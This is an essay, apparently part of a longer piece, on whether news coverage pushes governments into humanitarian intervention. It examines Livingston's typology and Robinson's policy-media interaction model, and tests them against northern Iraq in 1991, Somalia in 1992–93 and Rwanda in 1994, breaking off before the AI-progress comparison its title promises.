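# The CNN effect: whether news coverage pushes governments into humanitarian intervention, and what that implies for warnings about fast AI progress

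## What the CNN effect claims and how researchers test it

The CNN effect is the claimed power of news coverage to make governments act on a foreign crisis, typically by sending troops, aircraft or relief to people whose suffering has appeared on television. It is named after Cable News Network, the American channel that showed the bombing of Baghdad live in 1991, but the claim applies to news coverage in general. Political scientists, journalists and officials have argued over it since the early 1990s.

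The idea owed much to new equipment. In the 1980s, television crews in Lebanon sent their cassettes out by road, air or sea, so the pictures were old by the time they aired. A decade later, a crew could carry a satellite dish the size of a large umbrella into a war zone and transmit within minutes. Gowing (1994), in *Real Time Television Coverage of Armed Conflicts and Diplomatic Crises*, contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy had six days to think in private and his defence secretary did not turn on a television for two weeks.

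The end of the Cold War also mattered, because anti-communism had given American officials and journalists a shared sense of which foreign events were important and why. Robinson (1999), in *The CNN effect*, found that many observers expected journalists to choose their own stories and criticise foreign policy more freely once that shared view was gone.

Two interventions then seemed to confirm the expectation. In the spring of 1991 Western governments sent forces into northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees, and in December 1992 American troops landed in Somalia. A retrospective on E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics, links the spread of the term to these two cases. George Kennan, the retired diplomat who had framed the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, complained in the *New York Times* in 1993 that pictures of suffering Somalis had displaced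 the normal channels of policy-making. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought that the United States now made foreign policy in response to "impulse and image", where "image" meant television. Aid advocates also believed that coverage could move governments, but they wanted more of it. Robinson complains that hardly anyone on either side had checked whether this belief was true.

The CNN effect is hard to test because coverage of a crisis and a government's response can happen around the same time without either causing the other. The effect holds in a given case only if the government did something that it would not have done, or would not have done then, without the coverage.

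### Three effects under one name

Part of the trouble was that writers used the phrase "CNN effect" to mean several things. Livingston's *Clarifying the CNN Effect* (1997) distinguished three of them.

The agenda-setting effect is the one Kennan feared. Coverage raises an issue's priority, so that presidents and ministers take up what mid-level officials would otherwise have handled as routine. James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, thought television had defined the break-up of Yugoslavia as a crisis and left the Clinton administration to find something to do about it. He thought the excesses in Rwanda were at least as bad but drew no such response.

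The accelerant effect is the shortening of the time governments have to respond to events. Richard Haass, who served on the National Security Council during the Gulf War, recalled that if Saddam Hussein was speaking at four or five in the afternoon, the White House had to answer by half past four or five, in time for the evening news and before people in the Middle East went to bed. *Television News and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Gilboa, 2003) lists this time pressure among the constraints that live coverage puts on policy, along with the exclusion of experts and diplomats. Fast communication can also be useful. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington took six to eight hours to send and translate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast the message that ended the crisis over Radio Moscow because, as the American defence secretary remembered it, he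 feared that the Americans would attack before a cable arrived.

The impediment effect occurs when news coverage hinders a policy already under way. In its emotional form, pictures of the dead reduce public support for an operation. Leaders' fear of losing support this way when their own soldiers die is called the body-bag effect. In its military form, coverage reveals useful information to the enemy. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the allied forces in the Gulf War, told of an American network that reported an artillery duel involving the 82nd Airborne Division. Competent Iraqi intelligence officers could have worked out from the report that the division had moved far to the west.

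Only agenda-setting supports the claim that coverage makes governments intervene. Coverage can act as an accelerant only if a government is already deciding, and as an impediment only if there is an operation to impede. Much of the testimony quoted in favour of the CNN effect is about coverage making governments decide faster.

The size of the response matters too. Gowing, then diplomatic editor at the British broadcaster ITN, drew on more than a hundred interviews with officials and politicians. The reactions they described fall into three levels: strategic, tactical and cosmetic. A strategic response changes basic policy. Gowing found these rare, and his example is the decision to protect the Kurds inside Iraq. A tactical response is a limited measure that leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, as when the UN Security Council declared the besieged Bosnian town of Srebrenica a "safe area"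 in April 1993 without settling how to defend it. A cosmetic response is a gesture meant to relieve pressure. In August 1993, days after the BBC reported on a wounded five-year-old in Sarajevo named Irma Hadzimuratovic, Britain organised an airlift for her and 40 other patients. The airlift was cosmetic as policy, though Gowing thought it probably prevented several deaths. Cosmetic responses also include statements of horror that commit nobody to anything, which a senior British official called "pseudo decisions for pseudo action".

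Researchers will find the CNN effect nearly everywhere if they count every statement and airlift as a response, and almost nowhere if they count only reversals of policy. Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this choice of what to count, and more evidence would not remove that part.

Television coverage usually puts pressure on leaders indirectly. CNN's average American audience in the early 1990s was about 500,000 households, and British ministers told Gowing that they hardly ever watched the news. Several described hearing about an atrocity from wives, children or drivers who had seen it. Ministers were moved more by the reactions of newspaper columnists and legislators, a small group that did follow the coverage and that they could not ignore. Marlin Fitzwater, press secretary to the first President Bush, said that the pressure of television on a president's decisions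 was "always indirect". Audience figures are therefore a poor guide to the coverage's influence, and a minister who never saw the pictures may still have been influenced by them.

### The view that governments lead the news

Foreign-policy writers worried that television was driving government policy, but many media scholars thought that governments shaped what television reported. In *Theorizing the Influence of Media on World Politics*, Robinson (2001) loosely groups these scholars' work as "manufacturing consent", a phrase from a book by Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman, and finds two versions of their argument.

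In the executive version, journalists follow the current administration's line. Robert Entman compared American coverage of two airliners that militaries shot down by mistake in the 1980s. American journalists framed the Soviet downing of a Korean plane as a moral outrage and the American downing of an Iranian plane as a technical failure.

The elite version allows for more dissent. Daniel Hallin found that critical coverage of the Vietnam War appeared only after part of the Washington elite had turned against the war, although many people remember television as having turned the public against it. Lance Bennett used the term "indexing" for journalists' tendency to keep the range of views they report within the range voiced by officials. Criticism of the president appears in the news when Congress quarrels with the president and mostly disappears when the two agree.

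If indexing is right, critical coverage before an intervention is weak evidence that the coverage caused it, because officials who wanted the intervention may have prompted the coverage. Some scholars went further and concluded that coverage that starts with officials has no influence of its own. I think Robinson's objection to that conclusion is decisive.

 

A study of news sources can show who supplied a story, but not whether the coverage changed a government's decision. Even when an official gave the story to reporters, the coverage may have influenced a president who would have ignored the same official's memo.

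### Robinson's policy-media interaction model

In the elite version, critical coverage appears when officials disagree, which is also when a government is least sure of its policy. Coverage might therefore influence policy at those times, a possibility Hallin and Bennett did not pursue. Robinson built his policy-media interaction model on that possibility, using policy certainty and framing as its two variables.

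Policy certainty is the degree to which the parts of the executive agree and coordinate. A government is uncertain if it has no policy on an issue, if its departments disagree, or if its policy is a compromise so vague that nobody knows what follows from it. The idea came from the interview studies. Kofi Annan, then the UN's head of peacekeeping, told Gowing that when governments have a clear policy "television has little impact", but that without one they "have to do something or face a public relations disaster".

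Framing is how a report leads its audience to understand events. Robinson looks for empathy framing, which presents people in a crisis as victims who should be helped, together with critical framing, which faults the government, openly or by implication, for what it does or fails to do. Heavy coverage without such framing should put little pressure on governments. During Liberia's civil war in the 1990s, foreign reporters produced what one group of researchers called "bizarre documentary style coverage", which gave viewers a spectacle but no reason to ask anything of their governments.

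Hostile coverage can influence a government that is unsure of its policy because officials who already want a change can use the coverage when bargaining with their colleagues. If the government has no policy, it may make one to stop the bad press, and until it does, its spokesmen have no agreed answer to give reporters.

In *The News Media and Intervention*, Robinson (2000) measured coverage by counting daily articles in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, front-page appearances, and the minutes given to a crisis on the CBS evening news. Coverage counts as extensive if it stays on the front pages and at the top of the bulletins for several days. To assess framing, he examined the words journalists used about the victims and about Western policy; a typical critical phrase is "too little too late". Policy certainty cannot be counted this way, so he judged it by whether officials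 kept to one position or were still debating what to do, and then compared the result with other accounts of how the decision was made.

Crossing the two variables gives four combinations.

| Government policy | Coverage | What the model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | Extensive, with empathy and critical framing | Coverage can change policy: the CNN effect |
| Uncertain | Sparse, mixed or distancing | Coverage reflects the officials' argument without tipping it |
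| Certain | Extensive, with empathy and critical framing | The government keeps its policy and works harder to sell it |
| Certain | Supportive | Coverage builds support for what the government has already decided |

A government can be certain about intervening as well as about staying out, so heavy coverage before an intervention is not enough to place a case in the first row.

Robinson said in advance what would count for and against media influence. Uncertain policy and pro-intervention framing before interventions, and firm policy with supportive coverage where governments stayed out, would support it. The opposite pattern would count against it. Even one government that was demonstrably settled on staying out, but reversed itself under critical coverage with nothing else changed, would contradict the third row of the table. A run of divided governments that did nothing despite weeks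 of hostile coverage would cast doubt on the first row.

In practice the model is harder to refute than this suggests. Anyone who judges a policy's certainty after learning the outcome can always explain a reversal by saying the policy was less settled than it seemed. The judgement therefore has to rest on what officials said and wrote before the decision. A deeper problem is that, if Bennett is right about indexing, division among officials produces both the uncertain policy and the critical coverage, and might have changed the policy even without the coverage.

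### Why correlation proves nothing

The same difficulty affects any comparison of coverage with intervention. A worse famine attracts more reporters and more concern from governments, so coverage and intervention will rise together even if neither affects the other. They also rise together when policy drives coverage, since reporters go where governments announce that they are sending planes and soldiers.

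Livingston's figures suggest that official interest can strongly influence coverage. He counted mentions of the thirteen worst humanitarian emergencies by five American news organisations between January 1995 and May 1996. CNN mentioned Bosnia, where 3.7 million people were at risk, 3,062 times. It mentioned Sudan, with 4 million at risk, 54 times, and Ethiopia, with at least 3 million, three times. Need clearly doesn't explain these differences. Livingston argues that coverage typically follows official action and the presence of American troops. Even if such data showed that the most covered crises drew the most intervention, they would not show which came first.

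A dated timeline is the simplest remedy. For Somalia, Livingston and Todd Eachus plotted the daily number of television stories through the second half of 1992 and marked each official step along the curve. Coverage that rises only after a decision cannot have prompted it, unless officials acted out of fear of coverage to come. In 1992, for example, a British official who was told that a BBC team had reached the Bosnian town of Gorazde dreaded the pictures before anyone had broadcast them. Inferring that coverage prompted a decision because it came first is even less reliable. The coverage may have had no influence, and governments often announce decisions well after making them, so coverage that seems to come first may actually have followed the decision.

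Researchers can ask officials about their motives in interviews, which they cannot learn by counting news stories. But officials have reputations to protect, and few want to admit that a news bulletin changed their minds. In a later study by Gowing for the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1997), the former American defence secretary William Perry acknowledged the power of images that followed him from office to hotel room to home, and then spoke of "digging in my heels". Barbara McDougall, Canada's external affairs minister during the first years of the Yugoslav wars, believed that television had modified her policy but could not say how. Studies that rely on such testimony are vague too. Robinson pointed out that the journalist Warren Strobel wrote, in a single book, that the media could exert "strong influence" on policy, that they played only "a supplementary role", and that they did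 not cause intervention.

The third method is the natural experiment, in which coverage varies for a reason unconnected with the crisis. If an earthquake strikes on a day when another story dominates the news, its victims need just as much help, but fewer people hear about them. Researchers have used such coincidences to study foreign disaster relief. This method comes closest to answering the counterfactual question, but it needs many comparable events, and there are enough earthquakes and floods for this but not enough military interventions.

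### Northern Iraq, 1991

In March 1991, soon after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's surviving forces crushed a Shia rebellion in southern Iraq and then a Kurdish one in the north. The United States let both fail. Tens of thousands of Kurds fled into the freezing mountains on the Turkish border. Turkey normally kept journalists out of the region, but this time it admitted television crews with their satellite dishes.

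According to Gowing, the British prime minister, John Major, saw the pictures one Sunday morning. Against diplomatic advice, he worked out a plan "on the back of an envelope" on the way to a European summit in Luxembourg. Within days he persuaded his European partners, and then President Bush, to create protected enclaves inside Iraq, which soon became known as safe havens.

Martin Shaw, a British sociologist, argued that coverage caused this decision. He went through the news bulletins in order and found them increasingly critical of Western inaction. Journalists contrasted the refugees' suffering and their faith in Western leaders with those leaders' evasions, creating a challenge "which it became impossible for them to ignore". In Robinson's model, this coverage has both strong empathy framing and strong critical framing.

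Livingston reports a different explanation from Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser. Turkey was a NATO ally fighting a guerrilla war against part of its own Kurdish population, and its government could not accept a permanent settlement of Iraqi Kurds on or near the border. Scowcroft said that anxiety was "fundamentally what motivated us". Baker agreed, saying it was important to get the refugees back to Iraq once they had entered Turkey.

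Two facts support Scowcroft and Baker's account. First, gruesome pictures came out of northern Iraq while the rebellion was collapsing, but Baker confirmed that American policy then was to stay out regardless of what the pictures showed. The policy changed after the refugees had become a problem for Turkey. Second, the remedy suited Turkey, because havens inside Iraq took the Kurds back across the border. Well-supplied camps on the Turkish side might have satisfied viewers just as well.

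This weakens Shaw's case less than one might expect. On his reading, policy changed because coverage blamed Western leaders for inaction, and coverage of a massacre does not necessarily do that. Scowcroft himself stopped short of saying that the pictures made no difference: "with just television pictures, I don't know what our response would have been". He and Baker were also speaking for Washington, while the push for safe havens came from London. The pictures may explain why Major made the proposal, and Turkey may explain why Bush accepted it. Robinson criticises Shaw for studying the bulletins closely but the policy-makers hardly at all, which left him unable to rule out this explanation.

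Television crews could not reach the Shia in the southern marshes, no pictures came out, and no Western force went in to create a haven. But officials told Gowing that the Gulf states would not have hosted the kind of operation that Turkey was willing to support, so comparing the Shia with the refugees in the north does not isolate the effect of coverage. Turkey may also have influenced the coverage itself. If its government let television crews into the north because it wanted foreign help in moving the refugees, then Turkey's security concerns led to both the coverage and the intervention.

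Dated government papers could help decide between the two explanations. If American officials were drafting plans to return the refugees before the bulletins began criticising Western leaders, and the drafts cite Turkish requests, Shaw's claim is wrong about Washington. If Turkey had been pressing for some time without result, and the plans began only when the criticism peaked, Scowcroft's explanation is doubtful. The British papers matter as much, especially the advice Major received in the days before that Sunday and his reasons for rejecting it. Shaw relied on bulletins and Livingston on officials' memories, and neither source can establish the order of events inside two governments over a few days.

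## Somalia, 1992 to 1993: coverage followed the decision to send troops

The American intervention in Somalia is the standard example of the CNN effect. It is also convenient to check, because researchers can date President George H. W. Bush's two decisions in 1992, to fly in food in August and to send troops in November.

The dictator Mohammed Siad Barre fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991. The clans that had overthrown him then fought each other, and a severe drought made things worse. Armed gangs stole relief supplies because food had become a kind of money. More than 300,000 Somalis died in about a year of war and famine, and in July 1992 the UN's envoy estimated that another 1.5 million faced imminent starvation.

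The table below sets official acts beside the coverage. Poole (2005), in *The Effort to Save Somalia*, used military files and interviews to reconstruct much of the official side for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The information on coverage comes from Graybill (2004), *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*, which describes the work of Jonathan Mermin, a political scientist who in 1997 matched each full story on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news to what politicians in Washington had just said or done. Some of the dates for Congress come from *Working Case Study* (2020), a history of lawmakers' influence by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

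| 1992 | Official acts | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | The UN Security Council urges a cease-fire (23 January) | One full network story (5 January); a special edition of ABC's *Nightline* |
| February to March | The cease-fire begins in March, but fighting continues | Full network stories on 27 February and 2 March |
| April | The Council asks for 50 observers and agrees in principle to a security force | Very little |
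| May | No major American decision | Eight CNN reports in two weeks |
| Early July | A cable from Ambassador Smith Hempstone describes the famine to Washington | Very little on the networks |
| 22 July | Senator Nancy Kassebaum testifies to a House committee | Full story on ABC that evening |
| 27 to 31 July | The Council votes for a food airlift; the White House calls for "urgent attention" | Full story on CBS (31 July) |
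| 3 to 12 August | The Senate and the House pass resolutions; the UN announces 500 guards; Bush decides to help | No full network story |
| 13 August | Bill Clinton, Bush's election opponent, calls Somalia an important issue | Full story on ABC |
| 14 August | The White House announces an American food airlift | Network coverage jumps fivefold, with 55 minutes by mid-September |
| Mid-September to 8 November | The airlift continues while officials plan its end | 250 seconds on the three networks together |
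| 9 to 24 November | Senators and a House delegation call for action; officials debate sending troops | Four full network stories |
| 25 to 26 November | Bush chooses to send troops, and the White House makes it public | A second surge begins |
| 3 to 4 December | The Council authorises the force; Bush addresses the nation | 95 reports between 26 November and 9 December |
| 9 December | American troops land at Mogadishu | Network anchors are waiting for them |

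Accounts date the troop decision differently because they refer to different events. Bush chose the deployment at a White House meeting on 25 November, the White House made it public on the 26th, and he explained it to the country on 4 December. Accounts of the August airlift decision are harder to reconcile. Livingston and Eachus write that Bush decided on the airlift on 12 August, in meetings with his senior advisers. Poole writes that Bush agreed at about that time to fly in the UN's Pakistani guards, and that a committee of deputies approved the food airlift on the 14th. Both can be right if Bush had settled on a leading American role by the 12th and left the details to others.

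### Who put Somalia in the news

Aid officials were the first Americans to press for action on Somalia, and they sought news coverage. Livingston points out that the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance and its Food for Peace programme shipped some 12,000 tons of food there in 1991, long before most journalists took notice. But the office needed the White House and the Pentagon to get military aircraft or soldiers.

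Andrew Natsios, a senior official at the parent aid agency, told a House committee early in 1992 that Somalia was the worst humanitarian crisis in the world. He and his aides also gave interviews and news conferences in Washington and Africa. *The CNN Effect* (Strobel, 1996) quotes him as saying he used the news media "to drive policy".

A diplomatic cable about the famine upset President Bush weeks before the television networks began covering the famine in earnest. Hempstone, the ambassador to neighbouring Kenya, wrote what became known as the "Cable from Hell" after visiting Somali refugee camps in June. Scowcroft, the national security adviser, showed it to Bush, who wrote in the margin that it was "very, very upsetting" and asked for more information. Hempstone nevertheless opposed sending troops. He warned Washington against getting stuck in a quagmire, and officers on the Joint Staff,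 who wanted no part in Somalia, copied his warning into their own papers.

Kassebaum did want troops, though from the UN. She was the senior Republican on the Senate's Africa subcommittee and had just visited Somalia with the head of the disaster office. On 22 July she urged the House Select Committee on Hunger to support a UN security force, while the Bush administration insisted on a cease-fire first. That evening she appeared on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, and ABC's evening news ran a long report that featured her trip and testimony. Senator Paul Simon, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, backed her and said he wanted the country to do more without waiting for a Democratic president. CBS's story of 31 July likewise came after Senator Edward Kennedy asked why the United States was not moving in Somalia as it was in Yugoslavia, and after the White House called for urgent attention.

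Mermin concluded that television had acted "in concert with Congress and the White House" and not ahead of them. He also found that, as indexing would predict, the networks did not present the famine as a problem the United States could do something about until politicians in Washington had described it that way.

His method matches only network television stories to hearings, so it cannot show what the senators and their staff had been reading. Jane Perlez, for example, reported on the famine on the front page of the *New York Times* on 19 July, three days before Kassebaum's testimony.

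Livingston and Eachus charted coverage on the networks and, separately, on CNN, and official action came first there too. Network coverage grew fivefold almost overnight after the airlift announcement of 14 August, and the announcement that troops would go set off a second rise. An NBC executive explained that summer that the network would cover Somalia more because the relief effort was growing. The pattern was even clearer on CNN, which had covered Somalia sporadically or not at all before the airlift announcement.

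Strobel counts only 15 network reports in the more than seven months of famine before the August decision. Mermin lists just six for the same period, presumably because he counted only full stories.

### The decision to send troops

By November the airlift was failing. Gangs seized the food after it landed, and the UN's 500 Pakistani soldiers could not safely leave Mogadishu airport. Mohammed Farah Aideed, the most powerful warlord, demanded that the soldiers withdraw, and they came under fire in mid-November. Few American viewers would have known this, because the presidential election had pushed Somalia almost entirely off the evening news.

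Robinson measured the coverage before and after Bush's decision. In the three weeks before 25 November, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* together averaged 0.8 articles a day on Somalia and put it on the front page twice. CBS gave it a total of 3 minutes and 30 seconds, or ten seconds a night. Between the decision and the landing two weeks later, the newspapers averaged nine articles a day and CBS broadcast 131 minutes and 40 seconds, or about nine minutes a night.

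Robinson had picked Somalia as an easy case for the CNN effect and expected to find heavy coverage before the decision to send troops. He thought that even Livingston, Eachus and Mermin, despite their doubts about who had discovered the famine, had assumed that coverage triggered the deployment. *Operation Restore Hope and the Illusion of a News Media Driven Intervention* (Robinson, 2001) concludes that news coverage did not drive the intervention.

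The coverage after the decision helped Bush. It was sympathetic to the Somalis, emphasized the good the troops would do and gave little space to opponents. ABC, CBS and NBC sent their star presenters to meet the troops on the beach. Richard Boucher, then the State Department's spokesman, recalled that officials had to spend less time arguing for the intervention.

Members of Congress had prompted much of the little coverage that preceded the decision. Simon, Kassebaum and Senator Harris Wofford held a press conference on 9 November, and a House delegation led by John Lewis returned from Somalia and called the situation "an affront to humanity" on 18 November. CNAS says the delegation prompted long reports on all three networks and describes the coverage as extensive, which is hard to reconcile with Robinson's figures. But lawmakers could also press the administration directly. Lawrence Eagleburger,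 the acting secretary of state, remembered "intense pressure from a few key members", especially Kassebaum, and Bush later mentioned the views of Congress among his reasons for sending troops.

The biggest change in November was in the military's advice. For months the Joint Staff had resisted proposals to use American ground troops. On 20 November the Deputies Committee, made up of second-ranking officials from the main departments, considered a State Department plan for a larger UN force without American infantry. According to the declassified minutes, Paul Wolfowitz of the Defense Department objected that such a force was likely to "suck us in on the ground" anyway. General Barry McCaffrey, speaking for the Joint Staff, then told the committee that American combat troops could do the job. Five days later General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended a large US-led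 force, and Bush agreed.

These arguments concerned a failing UN mission and the risk of having to rescue it later on worse terms. They would have been just as strong if no one had been filming in Somalia. They explain why the US government refused to send soldiers in October but sent them in December, though not why it cared about the famine in the first place.

Planners did consider news coverage, but as a reason for caution. Poole quotes a Joint Staff paper of 24 November that warned against a large invasion partly because killing teenage bandits to save starving children "will not sell well on CNN". In *How Public Opinion Constrains the Use of Force*, Baum (2004) uses this operation to argue that public scrutiny can deter presidents from using force, particularly when the strategic stakes are modest. If he is right, the light coverage that autumn may even have made it easier for Bush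 to send troops.

### The case for television's influence

Bush held his decisive meetings on 12 August, two days before the White House announced the airlift. Also on the 12th, a White House representative told a committee of officials that the president's staff wanted to be seen taking a leading role in the relief effort. ABC's report of the 13th looks like the best candidate for a story that changed policy because it aired the day before the announcement, but it came after those meetings. Poole dates Bush's basic decision even earlier, to late July, and a working group on Somalia that the White House had ordered first met on 30 July. If that is right, CBS's report of the 31st also came too late. ABC's report of 22 July was the only full network story that summer to come early enough, and it aired on the day of Kassebaum's testimony and after Hempstone's cable.

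CNN's eight reports in May are harder to dismiss because they presented Somalia as a disaster that the United States could and should do something about, two months before Kassebaum testified. Livingston and Eachus's curves start in July, so they don't include these reports. Mermin allowed that the reports might have had some influence on Kassebaum and Simon behind the scenes. If they did, CNN helped set the agenda through the two senators, but nobody has shown that either acted because of the reports. Natsios had also been courting journalists since early in the year, so officials may have partly prompted the reports.

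Vivid pictures alone were also not enough. In January Ted Koppel had introduced *Nightline*'s film from Somalia as very disturbing and told viewers they had a moral obligation to know what was happening there. Livingston and Eachus found no evidence that senior officials changed policy in response.

Several people close to the events nevertheless credited television. *The Western Media and Africa* quotes Eagleburger as saying that it had "a great deal to do with" Bush's decision. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported on 27 September that the administration's interest had suddenly grown once pictures of starving children began appearing regularly on the nightly news in August. By the story counts, regular coverage began only after the airlift was announced, so within six weeks of the announcement the newspaper had the order backwards. Poole makes a similar mistake when he writes that graphic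 media accounts "drove policy" during the autumn, when the three networks together gave Somalia 250 seconds in nearly two months. His files and interviews are good evidence of what officers believed about the news, but he did not measure the coverage.

Bush's own testimony is the strongest evidence that television influenced the decision. He told the *Houston Chronicle* in 1999 that he and his wife saw "those starving kids" on television around mid-November 1992, and that he then called in Powell and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and told them to do something. Robinson's figures do not refute this, since a single report can move a president and the networks ran four full reports that month.

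Bush's account is limited evidence, partly because he was remembering an evening seven years earlier. Powell also remembered the meeting, but he said that neither Bush nor Scowcroft seemed anxious to send soldiers, and officials below them were already working on the failing UN mission. The report may have led Bush to ask for options sooner, but this is not the public pressure that Kennan feared. Bush had just lost the election and no longer needed votes, although Scowcroft thought he was concerned about his legacy.

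Coverage plausibly had a more modest influence in August. Herman Cohen, then the State Department's senior official for Africa, told Strobel that the government began by manipulating the press and ended up being manipulated by it. On this account, Natsios and Kassebaum created coverage that moved colleagues they could not have moved alone. The White House also had an image to protect. The Republican convention was about to open, and Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, had accused the West of caring only about the "rich man's war" in Yugoslavia. A president who wants people to see him act may be responding to coverage he expects.

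Strobel was sceptical of the CNN effect in general. But in an interview for *Media vs. Military*, a 1998 Common Ground radio programme, he said that pictures of starving Somalis "may have had some role" in prompting intervention, though only during a narrow window of time.

### The pictures from Mogadishu and the withdrawal

Television is more likely to have influenced the end of the operation than its start. The UN took over from the American-led force in May 1993, and on 5 June Aideed's militia killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The Security Council authorised the arrest of those responsible, and in August the United States sent special forces to hunt Aideed. Their raid in Mogadishu on 3 October turned into a long battle that killed 18 American soldiers.

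No American reporters were left in the city. *When Pictures Drive Foreign Policy* (Sharkey, 1993) explains that Reuters had withdrawn its staff after losing three people and had given a camera to Issa Mohammed, a Somali who had worked for it as a driver and assistant. He filmed a crowd dragging a dead American soldier through the streets. A freelancer working for CNN filmed another body and a captured pilot, Michael Durant.

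American channels showed the footage on 4 and 5 October. Thousands of viewers phoned Congress to demand withdrawal, and legislators cited the pictures and the calls in angry speeches. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, said the photographs had made the president "very angry" and given "a new urgency" to clarifying policy. On 7 October Clinton announced that all American troops would leave by 31 March 1994.

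The pictures did not have to lead to withdrawal, even though this looks like a clear case of the body-bag effect. They could just as well have produced a demand for revenge, and the administration did consider massive retaliation. Powell had argued that Americans who saw casualties on live television would become "madder" at the enemy, as long as they believed in the purpose of the fighting. The polls Livingston cites are ambiguous, because the more than half who disapproved of Clinton's handling of Somalia would include both people who wanted him to hit Aideed harder and people who wanted the troops home at once.

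Strobel thinks the pictures did so much damage because the mission had already lost its justification. The public had agreed to a cheap operation to feed people, and the administration had let it grow into nation-building and a manhunt without explaining the new goals or risks. Support in the polls was falling well before anyone saw the footage. In his 1997 book, which Graybill quotes, Strobel wrote that costs, duration and results had diverged from what people expected, and that the images of casualties "fell into this gap" rather than creating it.

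He also points out that the administration was already planning to leave when the battle took place. In September Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had told Boutros-Ghali that Washington wanted to pull out. Poole adds that Les Aspin, the defence secretary, was talking about an exit strategy and that Powell, on 30 September, his last day in office, advised Clinton to withdraw all American and UN troops.

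But these plans had changed very little on the ground. By Poole's account, the Deputies Committee adjusted its policy so subtly that commanders in the field could not act on the changes, and the special forces kept hunting Aideed until the day of the battle. Four days later, Clinton had set a deadline for withdrawal. The plans may explain why he chose withdrawal over retaliation, but not why he chose it that week. On the timing, American Foreign Relations, a reference work, seems right to give television more weight in the exit than in the entry, because the losses surprised Clinton and he was not prepared to ask an angry Congress to continue a mission that had suddenly become dangerous.

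Nobody can separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the deaths, because Americans learned of both within a day or two. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, Aideed's men had shot down a helicopter and killed three Americans on 25 September. Clinton set no deadline then, but three deaths are far fewer than 18, so the comparison proves little. Dee Dee Myers, Clinton's press secretary, said officials had decided that catching Aideed "wasn't worth a lot of American lives", and her explanation of the withdrawal didn't mention pictures.

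*Media Power and American Military Strategy* (2006), a thesis on Somalia and the Iraq War, found that heavy negative coverage in 1992 and 1993 had no discernible effect on how the American military fought in Somalia. The hunt for Aideed continued despite critical coverage before the battle, and ended only after 18 soldiers had died in a day.

The pictures were also selective. Thousands of Somalis demonstrated in support of the United States after the battle, but the American media did not show them at first, and viewers seldom saw the many Somali dead. Representative Richard Gephardt complained on 5 October that television did not always show the food getting through outside Mogadishu. News organisations later ran reports on what the operation had achieved, but by then Clinton had promised to withdraw.

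The experience led officials to expect that the next humanitarian operation would demand more of the United States. Strobel thinks that pictures of suffering had put pressure on Washington partly because helping seemed to require little sacrifice, and that Somalia probably weakened that pressure permanently. In May 1994, during the killing in Rwanda, the Clinton administration issued strict new conditions for sending American troops on such missions.

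## Rwanda, 1994: coverage of the killing without intervention

After going through the coverage of Rwanda for *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*, Graybill gave up the idea that nobody acted in 1994 because nobody saw pictures of the killing. Graybill had expected to confirm this explanation, which is common among people who think that pictures sent American soldiers to Somalia.

On 6 April 1994 missiles brought down a plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, over the capital, Kigali. Within half an hour soldiers and militiamen from the Hutu majority were setting up roadblocks and going from door to door with lists of people to kill. By mid-July they had murdered at least 500,000 people, and by many estimates more than 800,000, most of them from the Tutsi minority. They also hunted Hutu who supported a 1993 peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel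 army whose victory in the war ended the killing.

About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, but their mandate did not allow them to intervene. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, and on 21 April the UN Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

### How much television showed

The American networks started slowly. On 7 April ABC gave the plane crash 20 seconds, and CBS and NBC gave it 15 seconds each, according to a count by Livingston and Eachus that Graybill cites. ABC ran the first story longer than two minutes on 11 April. Coverage grew in May, when correspondents who had gone to South Africa for Nelson Mandela's inauguration became free to travel.

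Even so, Strobel found that the networks showed more of the slaughter than they had shown of Somalia at any time in 1992 before Bush sent troops. Somalia had received little coverage in that period, so the comparison doesn't show that Rwanda was heavily covered, but it rules out the explanation that the United States intervened in Somalia and not Rwanda because viewers had seen more of Somalia.

The genocide in Rwanda also competed with other stories for coverage. In Thompson's collection *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide* (2007), Anne Chaon of the French news agency AFP cites a study showing that six leading American newspapers ran twice as many articles on Bosnia as on Rwanda that April. James Martin complained in *Media Camouflage* (1994), an article for the magazine *America*, that *Newsweek* of 18 April gave three pages to the suicide of the singer Kurt Cobain and one to Rwanda. The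 O. J. Simpson murder case, which several writers also blame, got more network television time than Rwanda, but the murders in that case took place on 12 June, when most of Rwanda's victims were already dead.

Anyone who followed a serious newspaper could have known that something terrible was happening. The *New York Times* covered the violence every day, according to Hirji's *Between Victims and Perpetrators*. Pictures of the killing itself were rare. A British cameraman, Nick Hughes, filmed two people kneeling in a Kigali street moments before a death squad clubbed them to death, and CNN broadcast the film within hours, according to Africa Portal. Chaon knows of no other film of a massacre in progress. There was little demand for photographs. A month after returning to Paris, Patrick Robert of the Sygma agency had sold almost none of his.

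In July about a million Hutu fled the advancing RPF into eastern Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), and cholera broke out in their camps around the town of Goma. Over July and August the nightly news ran 15 per cent more reports on these refugees than it had run on the genocide. Reports on the refugees made up almost half of ABC's coverage of Rwanda that year and nearly 70 per cent of CNN's. The genocide had killed at least five times as many people as disease and violence did in the camps.

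### What reporters got wrong

Few American journalists knew much about Rwanda. According to the magazine article *Guerrillas in the Mist*, the *New York Times* ran ten stories on the country between January 1991 and December 1993, and the *Washington Post* ran none, although Rwanda was in civil war for most of that period.

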